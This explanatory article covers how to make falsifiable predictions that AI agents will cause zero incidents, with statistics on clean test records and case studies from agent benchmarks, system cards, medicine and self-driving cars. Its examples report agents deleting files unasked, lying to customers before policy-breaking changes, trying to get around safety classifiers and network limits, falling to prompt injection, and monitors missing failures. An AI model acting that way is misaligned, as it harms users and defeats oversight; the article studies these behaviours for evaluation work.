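# Pre-registered predictions of zero AI agent misbehaviour, why they fail and how to make them falsifiable

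## What does a prediction of zero incidents claim?

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a file system, a command line or an email account, that let it carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. Agents sometimes delete files, skip a required approval or try to get past a network restriction when nobody asked them to. Developers and researchers therefore state what an agent will not do, and a few put these statements on record before the outcome is known.

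The sentence "this agent will not delete files outside its folder" can mean at least three things, though it sounds exact. The same evidence can refute one of these meanings without refuting another.

A prediction of zero incidents may be a forecast about a definite batch of work, for example that no such deletion will happen in the next 20,000 tasks. This is a zero-count prediction. One confirmed deletion within the batch refutes it, but a later deletion does not. If the batch ends without a deletion, the prediction came true, even if largely by luck.

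The prediction may instead be a rate ceiling, a claim that such deletions happen in, for example, no more than one task in 10,000. People often mean something like this when they say that a bridge will not collapse. A single deletion usually doesn't refute a rate ceiling, because any ceiling above zero allows for some. More deletions than the stated rate could plausibly produce would count against it, and the parties have to agree beforehand on what counts as implausible.

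The speaker may instead mean that the agent cannot do it at all, so the rate is exactly zero. A single deletion under the stated conditions, at any time, refutes this impossibility claim, but it can't be proved by running more tasks without one. The support typically has to come from an operating system that denies the agent write access to everything outside the folder. The claim is then about the permissions, and a sceptic would do better to look for a gap in them than to watch the agent work.

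If the impossibility claim is true, the other two are true as well, but neither of them implies the impossibility claim. A zero-count prediction can also easily fail even when a rate ceiling for the same agent is correct.

### Runs, incidents and exposure

Suppose a developer tests the agent on 200 tasks and finds no deletion outside the folder. Users then give it 20,000 tasks. Each complete attempt at a task is a run. An incident is a run that someone has confirmed meets a written definition of the misbehaviour. The 200 test runs are a clean record because the developer found no incidents in them. The incident rate, p, is the probability that a run is an incident under stated conditions. People can't observe p directly, so they infer it from counts.

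Let p be 1 in 10,000, and let the runs be independent of one another. The 200 test runs then come out clean about 98 times in 100. The 20,000 runs in use produce two incidents on average, and they all stay clean only about 14 times in 100. So a developer who rightly believes "at most one in 10,000" and announces "none in the next 20,000" has announced something that is probably false. The agent did not get worse between the test and the release. (How far a clean record limits p is a statistical question, for which the usual shortcut is the rule of three: divide 3 by the number of clean runs.)

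The count of 200 may be too high. If the agent had no write access outside its folder in 50 of the test runs, and the developer lost the logs of another 30, only 120 runs could have revealed an incident. This number is the exposure, the count of runs in which an incident could occur and a person or program would look for it. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), a framework for testing agents, computes unsafe-behaviour rates only over tasks in which the agent reached a state where unsafe behaviour was possible. The correction matters most for weak agents. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open models in 13,968 runs of simulated office work, most of them on tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule. One small model, gpt-oss-20b, often used none of the work tools, and the researchers note that in some of its runs without a violation, it had simply failed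 to do the task.

Exposure can also be low in a large sample if the agents had no reason to misbehave in the cases counted. *The Agent Knew* (2026) looked at customer-service agents that change records, and at whether the agent first told the customer something false that made the change look permitted. Agents did so before 26% of 227 changes that broke policy and before none of 667 changes that policy allowed. An agent doesn't need to lie to make an allowed change look permitted, so those 667 cases are weak evidence of how honest the agents are when a lie would serve some purpose.

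A prediction of zero incidents also depends on what counts as an incident. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses a definition close to the example sentence. It marks a run for file deletion if at least one file of the original repository is missing at the end and the task did not ask for its removal. This excludes files that the agent deletes and then restores, as well as deletions that a permission error blocks. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) similarly counts only actions that visibly change the environment and leaves out risky intent. *OpenAgentSafety* adds a language model as judge to catch unsafe intentions and incomplete attempts too. Two honest testers using different definitions could therefore disagree about whether the same blocked deletion is an incident.

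Evaluations also differ in what they count as one attempt. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) found seventeen different units of "attempt" among the evaluations it reviewed. In *BARC-Bench* (2026), each agent attempts every task five times, and the main safety score credits a task only if all five attempts are free of violations. "No incidents in 100 tasks" would therefore mean 500 clean runs in *BARC-Bench*, but only 100 in an evaluation that runs each task once.

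### What pre-registration fixes

All these choices give researchers flexibility, and they are most tempted to use it once they have seen the results. The standard remedy is pre-registration, which *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) describes as publicly declaring hypotheses, experiments and analysis plans before running anything. This guards against inventing a hypothesis to fit results already seen (HARKing, for "hypothesising after the results are known"), trying different analyses until something looks significant (p-hacking), and reporting only the experiments that went well. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) proposes extending the practice to machine learning, where datasets are large and significance tests matter less, but researchers still have many choices in how they pose a problem and build and test a model.

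The record of a zero-incident prediction must define an incident and specify the agent's version, tools and permissions, which runs count, how to look for incidents, and who settles doubtful cases. It also needs a date that outsiders can check, because a statement written after 20,000 clean runs could not have turned out wrong, even if it has the same wording as one written before them. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, addresses this by keeping its registrations as dated files and printing each file's hash in the experiment logs. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file.

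A narrowly failed prediction in the same paper shows why registration is useful. The researchers had predicted that a general-purpose monitor would miss at most 10% of an agent's failures in the video game Kangaroo. It missed 4 of 34, or 12%, and the paper lists the prediction as failed. If they had decided afterwards that one of those four was not a failure, the count would have been 3 of 33, or 9%, and the prediction would have held. In another game, Seaquest, the monitor missed 21 of 50, too many for a small correction to change the result. A prediction of zero incidents is even more sensitive to reclassification, because if there was only one incident, reclassifying that run always makes the prediction hold.

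Developers can rescue a prediction about an agent in several ways. They may redefine an incident, for example by saying that a deleted file was temporary and that deleting temporary files was never meant to count. They may also exclude a run because the user's instructions were odd or a server had crashed. Extra runs can only hurt a prediction of zero incidents, so its defender would rather close the observation window early, while a critic could extend it until an incident occurs and then declare the prediction false. The defender of a rate ceiling may also want to extend the window. After three incidents in 10,000 runs, against a ceiling of one in 10,000, they might keep counting in the hope that a long stretch without incidents will bring the average down. A written definition of an incident, written grounds for exclusion and a fixed end to the observation window prevent these changes,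 or at least make them visible.

Registration does not force anyone to publish a failure. A team could register ten predictions and mention only the three that came true, so *Blind to What They Can Fix* lists every registered prediction with its outcome. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) also reports the failure of its central prediction, that agents working from worsening evidence would become less decisive before they became less accurate. The researchers registered this prediction before they had any data on it, and their experiments refuted it twice, in opposite directions.

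*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* notes that even psychologists disagree about whether pre-registration suits computational work, where people adjust their methods as they go. One answer is to register the procedure for adjusting them. The problem is acute for an agent that its developer updates every few weeks, because the version that misbehaves may not be the version named in the prediction.

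### Zeros in print

Zeros are common in agent papers and in system cards, the documents developers publish about the testing of a new model. The examples below are all reports of past results.

Do and colleagues give the clearest case. They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found no unrequested file deletion in 600 runs that required writing code or in another 200 that required executing or testing a function. In 200 runs of file-management tasks, the agent deleted files without being asked in 24 (12%). The 0.00% in the table is not a rounded figure, because even one deletion in 600 runs would have appeared as 0.17%. A reader who saw only the coding runs would have seen many runs and no incidents of almost exactly the behaviour in the example sentence.

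*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers had four models act as research assistants at a simulated AI company and found "no instances of research sabotage". The report gives rates but not the total number of runs. The finding of zero depends on human judgement. An automated grader flagged some runs as sabotage, but people who reviewed a subset of them concluded that all were false alarms. Souly and colleagues do not make a forecast from this result. They point out that a model might sabotage research only when confident it would escape notice, and that they tried a limited set of scenarios.

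Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) reports a third zero. Monitoring of the model's use inside the company found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), malicious actions or evasion of oversight. The statement doesn't include the number of completions (individual model outputs) that Anthropic monitored. Just before it, the card reports occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That could still be close to a hundred in a million completions. The card adds that these attempts served the user's task and no independent goal, so the zero seems to depend partly on how Anthropic classifies misbehaviour by purpose.

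Security tests tend to be better at reporting the number of trials. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the Opus 5 system card lists an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. VentureBeat compared that result with another from the Opus 4.6 system card, in which a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model worked through a graphical interface with extended thinking on and safeguards off.

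A result of zero incidents can easily read as a claim that the behaviour is impossible. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on requests such as cancelling a customer's flight reservation when two reservations matched the name. Claude Opus 5.5 and two recent GPT models went ahead in 0% of runs if the search result counted or listed the second reservation, but in 93 to 100% if it returned only the first and gave no hint of another. The abstract says in the present tense that the newest models "never act" after opening the second record. The zero is a count from runs made in October 2026, and the paper notes in a footnote that later models may differ.

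"0% observed" describes only completed runs, so later runs can't contradict it. If Claude Code deletes a stranger's file on its next coding task, "none in 600" is still true of the earlier runs. A prediction also has to specify which further runs it covers, under what conditions, and which of the three senses is meant. Someone could cite the same clean record for "none of the next 600 coding runs", "at most one coding run in 200" and "it cannot happen", but it supports these claims to very different degrees.

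OpenAI made a real forecast of model behaviour before it released GPT-5.4 Thinking. It registered the rates at which it expected 20 kinds of undesired behaviour to appear in use and later measured them, so each estimate could be wrong by a measurable amount. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains the method, which replays recent conversations with the new model in place of the old one. Across several releases, most of them studied in retrospect, the predictions were off by a median factor of 1.5. OpenAI also registered a hypothesis of no new misbehaviour, which is closer in form to a zero-count prediction. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, so a behaviour that never appeared in the simulation could still occur several hundred times in a hundred million messages.

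## What does a clean record show about the true rate?

The developer whose agent deleted nothing outside its folder had 120 test runs that could have revealed a deletion, so the observed rate is 0%. But many true rates could have produced that result, and the clean runs rule out only the higher ones.

If the agent deleted files in 10% of runs, 120 clean runs in a row would occur about three times in a million, which is rare enough to dismiss that rate. At a rate of 1%, the same record would occur about 30% of the time. The test is therefore very weak evidence against a 1% rate, which would lead to about 200 deletions over the 20,000 tasks from users.

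### Deriving the bound

Let p be the incident rate. One run is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. They reject a rate if a clean record of this length would have had less than a 5% chance under it. The highest rate that escapes rejection is the upper confidence bound, and to find it one sets the chance equal to 0.05 and solves for p:

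(1 − p)^n = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/n)

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 120 clean runs this gives 2.47%, or about one run in 41.

The rule of three is popular because it avoids taking a 120th root, which few people can do in their heads. Cook derives it in two steps in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*. Taking the natural logarithm of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is −2.996, or about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p is about 3 and p is about 3/n.

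| Clean runs (n) | Exact 95% bound | Rule of three (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31.2% | 37.5% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15.0% |
| 120 | 2.47% | 2.50% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.300% |
| 100,000 | 0.00300% | 0.00300% |

Both steps raise the answer slightly, so the shortcut never gives a bound that is too low. It becomes useless for very small samples, because after three clean runs it gives 100%, while the exact bound is 63%. With ten times as many clean runs, the bound falls to about a tenth, but it never reaches zero.

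The derivation assumes that the runs are independent, that every run has the same rate p, and that someone would notice every incident. Agent tests often violate at least one of these assumptions, usually in a way that makes n clean runs weaker evidence than they appear. Even when all three hold, the bound applies only to the kind of run that produced it. Do and colleagues recorded 600 clean coding runs for Claude Code, which give a bound of 0.5%. That bound doesn't conflict with the agent's 12% deletion rate in file management, because it applies only to coding.

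The bound also depends on the unit. One of Cook's readers asked how 200 sentences without a typo could give the same 1.5% as 200 pages without one. Cook answered that one is a probability per sentence and the other a probability per page. A developer could likewise count 120 clean runs of 50 actions each as 6,000 clean actions and report a bound of 0.05%. That is one-fiftieth of the 2.5% bound per run, but it adds up to about 2.5% over 50 actions.

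The number 3 comes from choosing 95% confidence. For a confidence level C the constant is −ln(1 − C), so 99% confidence gives 4.6/n, or 0.46% after 1,000 clean runs. The stricter level makes sense when an underestimate would have serious consequences, or when a developer makes many claims at once. If a developer sets a separate 95% bound for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, up to one of the 20 bounds could be too low on average.

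A third constant, 3.7, often appears because much statistical software reports two-sided intervals. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, and −ln 0.025 is about 3.7. Bland's *Detecting a single event* uses this constant, so its upper limit for 1,000 cases without an event is 0.37%, not 0.30%. When the count is zero, the lower limit is also zero, so the upper limit is a one-sided bound at 97.5% confidence. The constant 3.7 is the right choice when the result will be compared with rates that have two-sided intervals, such as the 24 deletions in 200 file-management runs. If the only concern is that the rate may be too high, 3/n is enough.

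### What "95% confidence" means

For 120 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is 2.5%. The 95% means that, whatever the true rate is, the method gives a bound below it in at most 5% of tests. This is easily misread as a 95% probability that the rate is below 2.5%, an error that matters more for a clean record than for most data.

Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 agents on 120 runs each, and every agent has a true rate of 3%. About 26 of them will have no incidents. The rule gives these agents an upper bound of 2.5%, which is too low. The other 974 have at least one incident, and the full method, which also handles counts above zero, gives each of them an upper bound above 3%. The method therefore fails for 2.6% of the agents, which is well within its allowed error rate, but these include every agent with a clean record.

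Suppose a second laboratory tests 1,000 agents whose operating system prevents them from deleting anything. All 1,000 have clean records, and the 2.5% bound is correct for each. Someone who sees only one clean record of 120 runs would calculate the same bound in either laboratory, but the probability that it is correct for that agent is 0% in the first and 100% in the second. That probability depends on what the agents were like before testing.

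James Hanley, who helped to make the rule of three famous, explains in the textbook chapter *Statistical Inference* that probability statements are indirect in the approach that uses confidence bounds. They describe the data and the performance of the procedure, not the rate itself. In *Probabilistic Parameter Estimates that Require Less Small Print*, Hanley (2026) concedes that people still commonly misread confidence intervals despite all the warnings, and he now urges teachers to start with a more direct approach.

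### Origins in medicine

In 1981 Louis published a paper in *The American Statistician* on confidence intervals after zero events, but doctors made the rule famous. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented it in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1983. Their examples include a surgeon with a perfect record, a vaccine trial without major side effects and an airline that has never had a fatality, as quoted in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002).

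Twelve years later, keyhole surgery was spreading quickly, and some surgeons claimed series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, collected well-known published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations. None reported an injury to a major blood vessel that caused death or the loss of a limb. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations for a series of about 750 patients to 12 in 100 for a series of about 25. Eypasch and colleagues thought it "premature or even irresponsible" to call an operation the method of choice based on one such series. They also warned against the opposite mistake of treating a small series' high bound as evidence that the operation is more dangerous, since the bound is high only because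 the series contains little information.

The 3/n shortcut was recommended for more than 30 patients, although at 20 it is only about one percentage point above the exact bound. In 1997, Jovanovic and Levy proposed alternatives for small samples, including 3/(n + 1), which is nearly as easy to remember. After eight clean runs it gives 33.3%, much closer to the exact 31.2% than the original rule's 37.5%. Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, settled on 3/(n + 1.7), which is within about 1% of the exact bound for three or more trials. These corrections matter for an agent evaluation with a handful of very long tasks but are negligible with 1,000 runs.

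### The Bayesian reply

Jovanovic and Levy derived 3/(n + 1) by a different method, Bayesian statistics, which does allow a probability statement about the rate. It requires a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of p seemed before the test. Multiplying the prior by (1 − p)^n and rescaling gives the posterior, which describes how plausible each value is after n clean runs. From the posterior, one can calculate the value that p is below with 95% probability.

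The beta distributions are a convenient family of priors. Beta(a, b) carries as much information as a + b imaginary earlier runs with a incidents, and n clean runs turn it into Beta(a, b + n). The obvious choice for someone who doesn't want to put in any opinion is Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. It leads almost exactly to the rule of three, so someone who actually holds that prior can say that p is probably below 3/n.

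But few people start from a uniform prior, and Winkler and colleagues show that other priors with an equal claim to neutrality give different answers. Statisticians also use Beta(0.5, 0.5), known as the Jeffreys prior, and Beta(0, 0). After 1,000 clean runs, the 95% upper limit is 0.30% with the uniform prior and about 0.19% with the Jeffreys prior, and it approaches zero as the prior approaches Beta(0, 0). The spread is wider in small samples. With 20 clean trials, Winkler and colleagues find limits from almost zero to 13.3%.

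In most problems such priors hardly matter, because the data soon outweigh them. Hanley's textbook chapter makes the general point that the two approaches often give similar numbers. The choice of prior matters more when the count is zero. The Jeffreys prior puts much of its weight near 0% and near 100%, and a clean record removes the weight near 100% but leaves the weight near 0%. All these priors also give a 50% chance that the rate is above one half, which hardly anyone believes of a drug reaction or of an agent that has gone on sale.

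Statisticians have drawn different conclusions from this. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) found that only two of the common neutral priors, the uniform prior and one due to Zellner, agree with the rule of three, and they recommended the uniform prior. In *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, Semkow (2023) found no acceptable solution for zero counts in classical statistics and argued for Bayesian limits. Winkler and colleagues would rather give up the search for a neutral prior and use one based on what people already know.

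Winkler and colleagues' main example is a contrast agent, which radiologists inject to make scans clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old rate. A doctor who used that bound as an estimate would stay with the old agent. Suppose instead that the doctor expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old and is 95% sure that its rate is below 0.75%. A beta prior with these properties carries only as much weight as 28 imaginary patients. After the 167 real ones, the posterior mean is 0.022% and the 95% upper limit is 0.11%. Winkler and colleagues then varied the strength of the prior from 1 imaginary patient to 5,000, and the limit never rose above 0.4%.

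*The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) also argues that a cautious estimate of an error rate can lead to a reckless conclusion. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects one newborn in 250,000. The probability that she had it depended on the test's false-positive rate, for which the only evidence was a clean record. If that rate was zero, she certainly had the disorder, but a rate of just 1 in 13,000 reduces the probability to 4.9%. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 13,000, which reduces it to about 2%. The Bayesian estimate of the rate, from a prior based on medical advice, was 1 in 14,000, which makes the probability 5.3%. The cautious upper bound therefore made a dangerous disease look less likely than it was.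 The same can happen when a monitor flags an agent run after watching 13,000 harmless runs without a false alarm.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several rule-of-three bounds compounds their pessimism. Suppose three kinds of misbehaviour each have their own clean test of 1,000 runs. Each test gives an upper bound of 0.3%, and the three bounds add up to 0.9%. But if the three true rates added up to more than about 0.3%, the chance of all three tests staying clean would be less than 5%, so the upper bound on the combined rate is about 0.3%.

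These objections are right about decisions, but they don't make the confidence bound a bad way to report a test. Casey's case goes wrong because it treats an upper limit as the best estimate, which nobody who understands the bound needs to do. The contrast-agent example depends on a long record for the old product and on doctors who agree that the new one is probably similar. The developer and a critic of a new AI agent usually have no such agreement. If the developer may choose the prior, 167 clean runs can support a limit of 0.11%, and the critic can fairly reply that most of the improvement over 1.8% came from the developer's opinion. Calculating the confidence bound requires no opinion about the agent, and the critic can check it with a pocket calculator.

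The bound is therefore the better summary for a public prediction that doubters should be able to test, but an openly debated prior is better for deciding whether to release the agent or how much to spend on guarding against it. Publishing the number of runs serves both purposes, because anyone with their own prior can then calculate a posterior.

### How many clean runs does a target rate require?

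To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below a ceiling p0, a developer needs ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p0) clean runs, or about 3/p0. A ceiling of 1% requires 299 clean runs, one in 1,000 requires 2,995, and one in 10,000 requires 29,956. The 120 runs in the file-deletion example are 0.4% of the number required for a ceiling of one in 10,000.

The same numbers can be used to work out how large a test must be to have a 95% chance of showing at least one incident if the rate is p0. Drug regulators and trial designers often face this question. If a medicine causes a serious reaction in one patient in 1,000, a trial needs 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing even one case, as a BMJ blog post (2017) explains. The US Food and Drug Administration used the same arithmetic when it recommended that a company consider a study of about 9,000 patients for the antibiotic solithromycin, to exclude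 serious liver injury at a rate of about one in 3,000. The blog On Biostatistics (2017) called that size unusual for a study before approval and not feasible for the type of pneumonia the drug was meant to treat.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the best-known calculation of this kind in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*. They asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are no more deadly than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile counts as a run, p0 is 0.0000000109, and dividing 2.996 by this gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015 without a death. By the rule of three, this record supports a ceiling of about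 230 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly 200 times the human rate.

The required mileage depends heavily on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level, about 64 million miles without a death would be enough, compared with over 420 million at 99%. The kind of harm matters even more. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so roughly 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show an injury rate as low as that of human drivers.

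These distances all assume that nothing goes wrong, so Kalra and Paddock call them lower bounds. One death along the way would raise the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. A developer who needs a clean record to support a ceiling can also fail the test with an agent that meets the target. If an agent's true rate is one in 20,000, half the target of one in 10,000, it has only a 22% chance of completing the required 29,956 runs without an incident. To have a 95% chance, its true rate would have to be about one in 585,000, nearly 60 times lower than the target. A developer whose agent is only somewhat better than the target needs a longer test that allows for a few incidents.

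Measuring a low rate takes far more evidence than setting a ceiling on it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate of self-driving cars to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Derek Jones, a software researcher, dismissed this figure on a mailing list about system safety in December 2025, questioning why the fleet should be only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars on the road for an hour a day, 250 days a year, it would take 14 years.

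The objection has more force for AI agents, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and needs no roads to test them. For a rate of one in 10,000, the required test is large but practical. Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Kalra and Paddock were asking what one can know before allowing large numbers of cars onto the roads. Miles driven by 100,000 customers come too late for that decision, and the first million tasks that users give an agent come too late for the decision to release it.

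Strigini also thinks that the RAND calculation leaves out too much, because it considers only a car's miles without an accident. He and Bev Littlewood analysed the problem in Bayesian terms in 1993, using airliners as the example. To claim from a clean record alone that an aircraft has fewer than one accident per billion flying hours, engineers would need about three billion hours without an accident. A new type flies so few hours by comparison before certification that they add almost nothing to the engineers' existing confidence. If the target rate for an agent is very low, most of the evidence that it meets that rate must likewise come from something other than clean runs, such as restricted file permissions.

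## Why can a clean test be followed by an incident in use?

An agent usually does far more work after release than it did in testing. It can therefore pass its test and later cause an incident without having changed, as the file-deletion example showed. The chance of this happening depends on the ratio of future runs to clean test runs.

When the incident rate p is small, the chance that m future runs are all clean, (1 − p)^m, is very close to e^(−mp), where mp is the average number of incidents in those runs. The chance of no incidents is 37% when mp is 1 and 5% when mp is 3. A test of n runs produces np incidents on average, so when n is much smaller than m, a rate can be low enough that the test will probably be clean but high enough that an incident in use is likely. The range of such rates widens as m/n, the exposure ratio, grows.

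When future runs outnumber test runs by more than about 58 to one, a clean test and a later incident are each at least 95% likely at some rates of misbehaviour. With 1,000 test runs and 100,000 future runs, these rates lie between about one in 33,000 and one in 19,500. The developer in the file-deletion example has 120 useful test runs and 20,000 tasks ahead, a ratio of 167, so the range is roughly one in 6,700 to one in 2,300.

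Engineers already reason this way about aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, defend the airliner target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours by considering the risk across a fleet. Even if a critical system meets the target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure from that system, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

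### Forecasting the next runs

The developer doesn't know p, so e^(−mp) can't be used directly as a forecast. The Bayesian approach averages the chance of m clean runs over all the rates that remain plausible after the test. With a uniform prior, the answer is simple:

P(next m runs clean, given n clean runs) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

One can derive this forecast without calculus. The uniform prior treats p as a random number between 0 and 1. Give each run its own random number from the same range, and the run is an incident if its number is below p. The first n runs are all clean exactly when p is the lowest of n + 1 numbers, which has probability 1/(n + 1). The next m runs are clean too exactly when p is the lowest of all n + m + 1 numbers, which has probability 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second probability by the first gives the forecast.

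For a single future run, the formula becomes Laplace's rule of succession, (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 1,000 clean runs, this rule gives a 99.9% chance that the next run is clean, but the general formula gives only a 1% chance that the next 100,000 are all clean.

The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on rates near zero, so it gives a higher chance of no incident, about √(n/(n + m)). For 1,000 clean runs and 100,000 future ones, that chance is 10%. The table also shows the chance of no incident if the true rate equals the 95% upper bound of about 3/n.

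| Future runs after 1,000 clean runs | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | Rate at the 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 99.5% | 97% |
| 100 | 91% | 95% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 71% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 30% | almost 0% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 10% | almost 0% |

The percentages depend almost entirely on the ratio of future runs to clean test runs, so the last row would be the same for 10,000 clean runs followed by a million future ones. When the two periods are equally long, a developer who starts from the uniform prior should put the chance of another clean period at about 50%.

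Littlewood and Strigini reached the same result for software that runs continuously. If an observer with no prior knowledge has watched a program work for t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that it works for another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). They admit that people can dispute how to represent ignorance mathematically, but note that this doesn't close the gap of several orders of magnitude between the reliability that safety-critical software often needs and what testing can show. The last row of the table supports them, because the two priors differ by a factor of ten and neither gives a developer a good reason to predict zero.

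### How much testing would a 95% forecast need?

Suppose a developer wants to be 95% sure that the next m runs will contain no incident. The number of clean test runs they need depends on which incident rate they assume.

Using the upper confidence bound means requiring a 95% chance of success even at the highest rate that the test failed to reject:

e^(−3m/n) = 0.95, so n is about 58m

With the uniform prior:

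(n + 1)/(n + m + 1) = 0.95, so n is about 19m

With the Jeffreys prior:

√(n/(n + m)) = 0.95, so n is about 9m

The required test sizes differ because each calculation uses a different average incident rate. When incidents are unlikely, the chance of at least one is roughly m times that rate. The confidence-bound calculation uses a rate of 3/n. The Bayesian calculations use the posterior mean, which is about 1/n with the uniform prior and about 1/(2n) with the Jeffreys prior. Setting m times each rate equal to 5% gives n = 60m, 20m and 10m, respectively. The exact formulas give slightly lower values.

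The confidence-bound route needs no prior, but it requires the most testing because it applies two safety margins. It assumes an incident rate that is probably too high, then requires a 95% chance of zero incidents at that rate.

A 95% forecast of zero incidents in 20,000 future tasks requires about 1.17 million, 380,000 or 185,000 clean runs, depending on which of the three routes is used. Supporting a claim that the rate is at most one in 10,000 would take only about 30,000. With 1,000 clean runs, the forecast can cover only the next 17, 52 or 108 tasks. A developer who can't enlarge the test could predict a much shorter period, but few users would care about the first 17 tasks.

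Even the multiple of 19 depends on accepting the whole uniform prior. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) start with software that has handled 4,602 demands without a failure. Under the uniform prior, this record supports 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will be free of failures, 90% for the next 500 and 82% for the next 1,000. They then suppose that an assessor accepts only the probabilities this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. Many priors share these three probabilities, and they look for the one that gives the most pessimistic forecast.

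The worst prior puts nearly all its weight on a single failure rate, about one in 4,400 in this example. At that rate, the software has a fair chance of passing the test but can still fail afterwards. Supporting the same three forecasts under this prior would take between about 47,000 and 52,000 clean demands, ten to eleven times as many. A cautious assessor with no firm opinion about how the plausible rates are distributed would therefore need far more testing than 19m.

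A belief that the rate may be exactly zero has the opposite effect. Salako and Muhammad show that the forecast probability of no failures never falls below the probability that the software has no fault, as judged after testing, however many demands lie ahead. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the operating system blocks every deletion outside the folder. If it doesn't block them all, the developer considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After 1,000 clean runs, the probability that the block works is 99.9%, and the forecast probability of no such deletions in the next 100,000 tasks is about the same.

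How much that helps depends on how often a failed block would lead to a deletion. If it would do so in only one task in 10,000, the same 1,000 clean runs raise the probability that the block works from 50% to just 52%. The test is much more likely to expose an agent that deletes files constantly than one that rarely does.

### Learning more from each test query

All these calculations are based only on whether each test run was clean. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query may produce a harmless answer 999 times and a harmful one the next time. The risk of a harmful answer may therefore differ greatly between two test runs that were both clean.

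*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses differences between queries to forecast behaviour that a test didn't show. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a randomly sampled response shows the behaviour. If m future queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₘ and each receives one response, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₘ). A few queries with unusually high probabilities often account for most of this risk, and a small test may not include any of them.

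The method estimates how risky those missing queries probably are. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and transform each into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that these scores should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten scores and extend it.

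For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. A tenfold increase in queries has then reduced the number in the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the number falls to 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. A deployment with 100,000 queries would then probably include one that elicits the behaviour in about 1.7% of responses, a far higher rate than for any query in the test.

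Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000, and checked them against samples of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the risk in 90,000.

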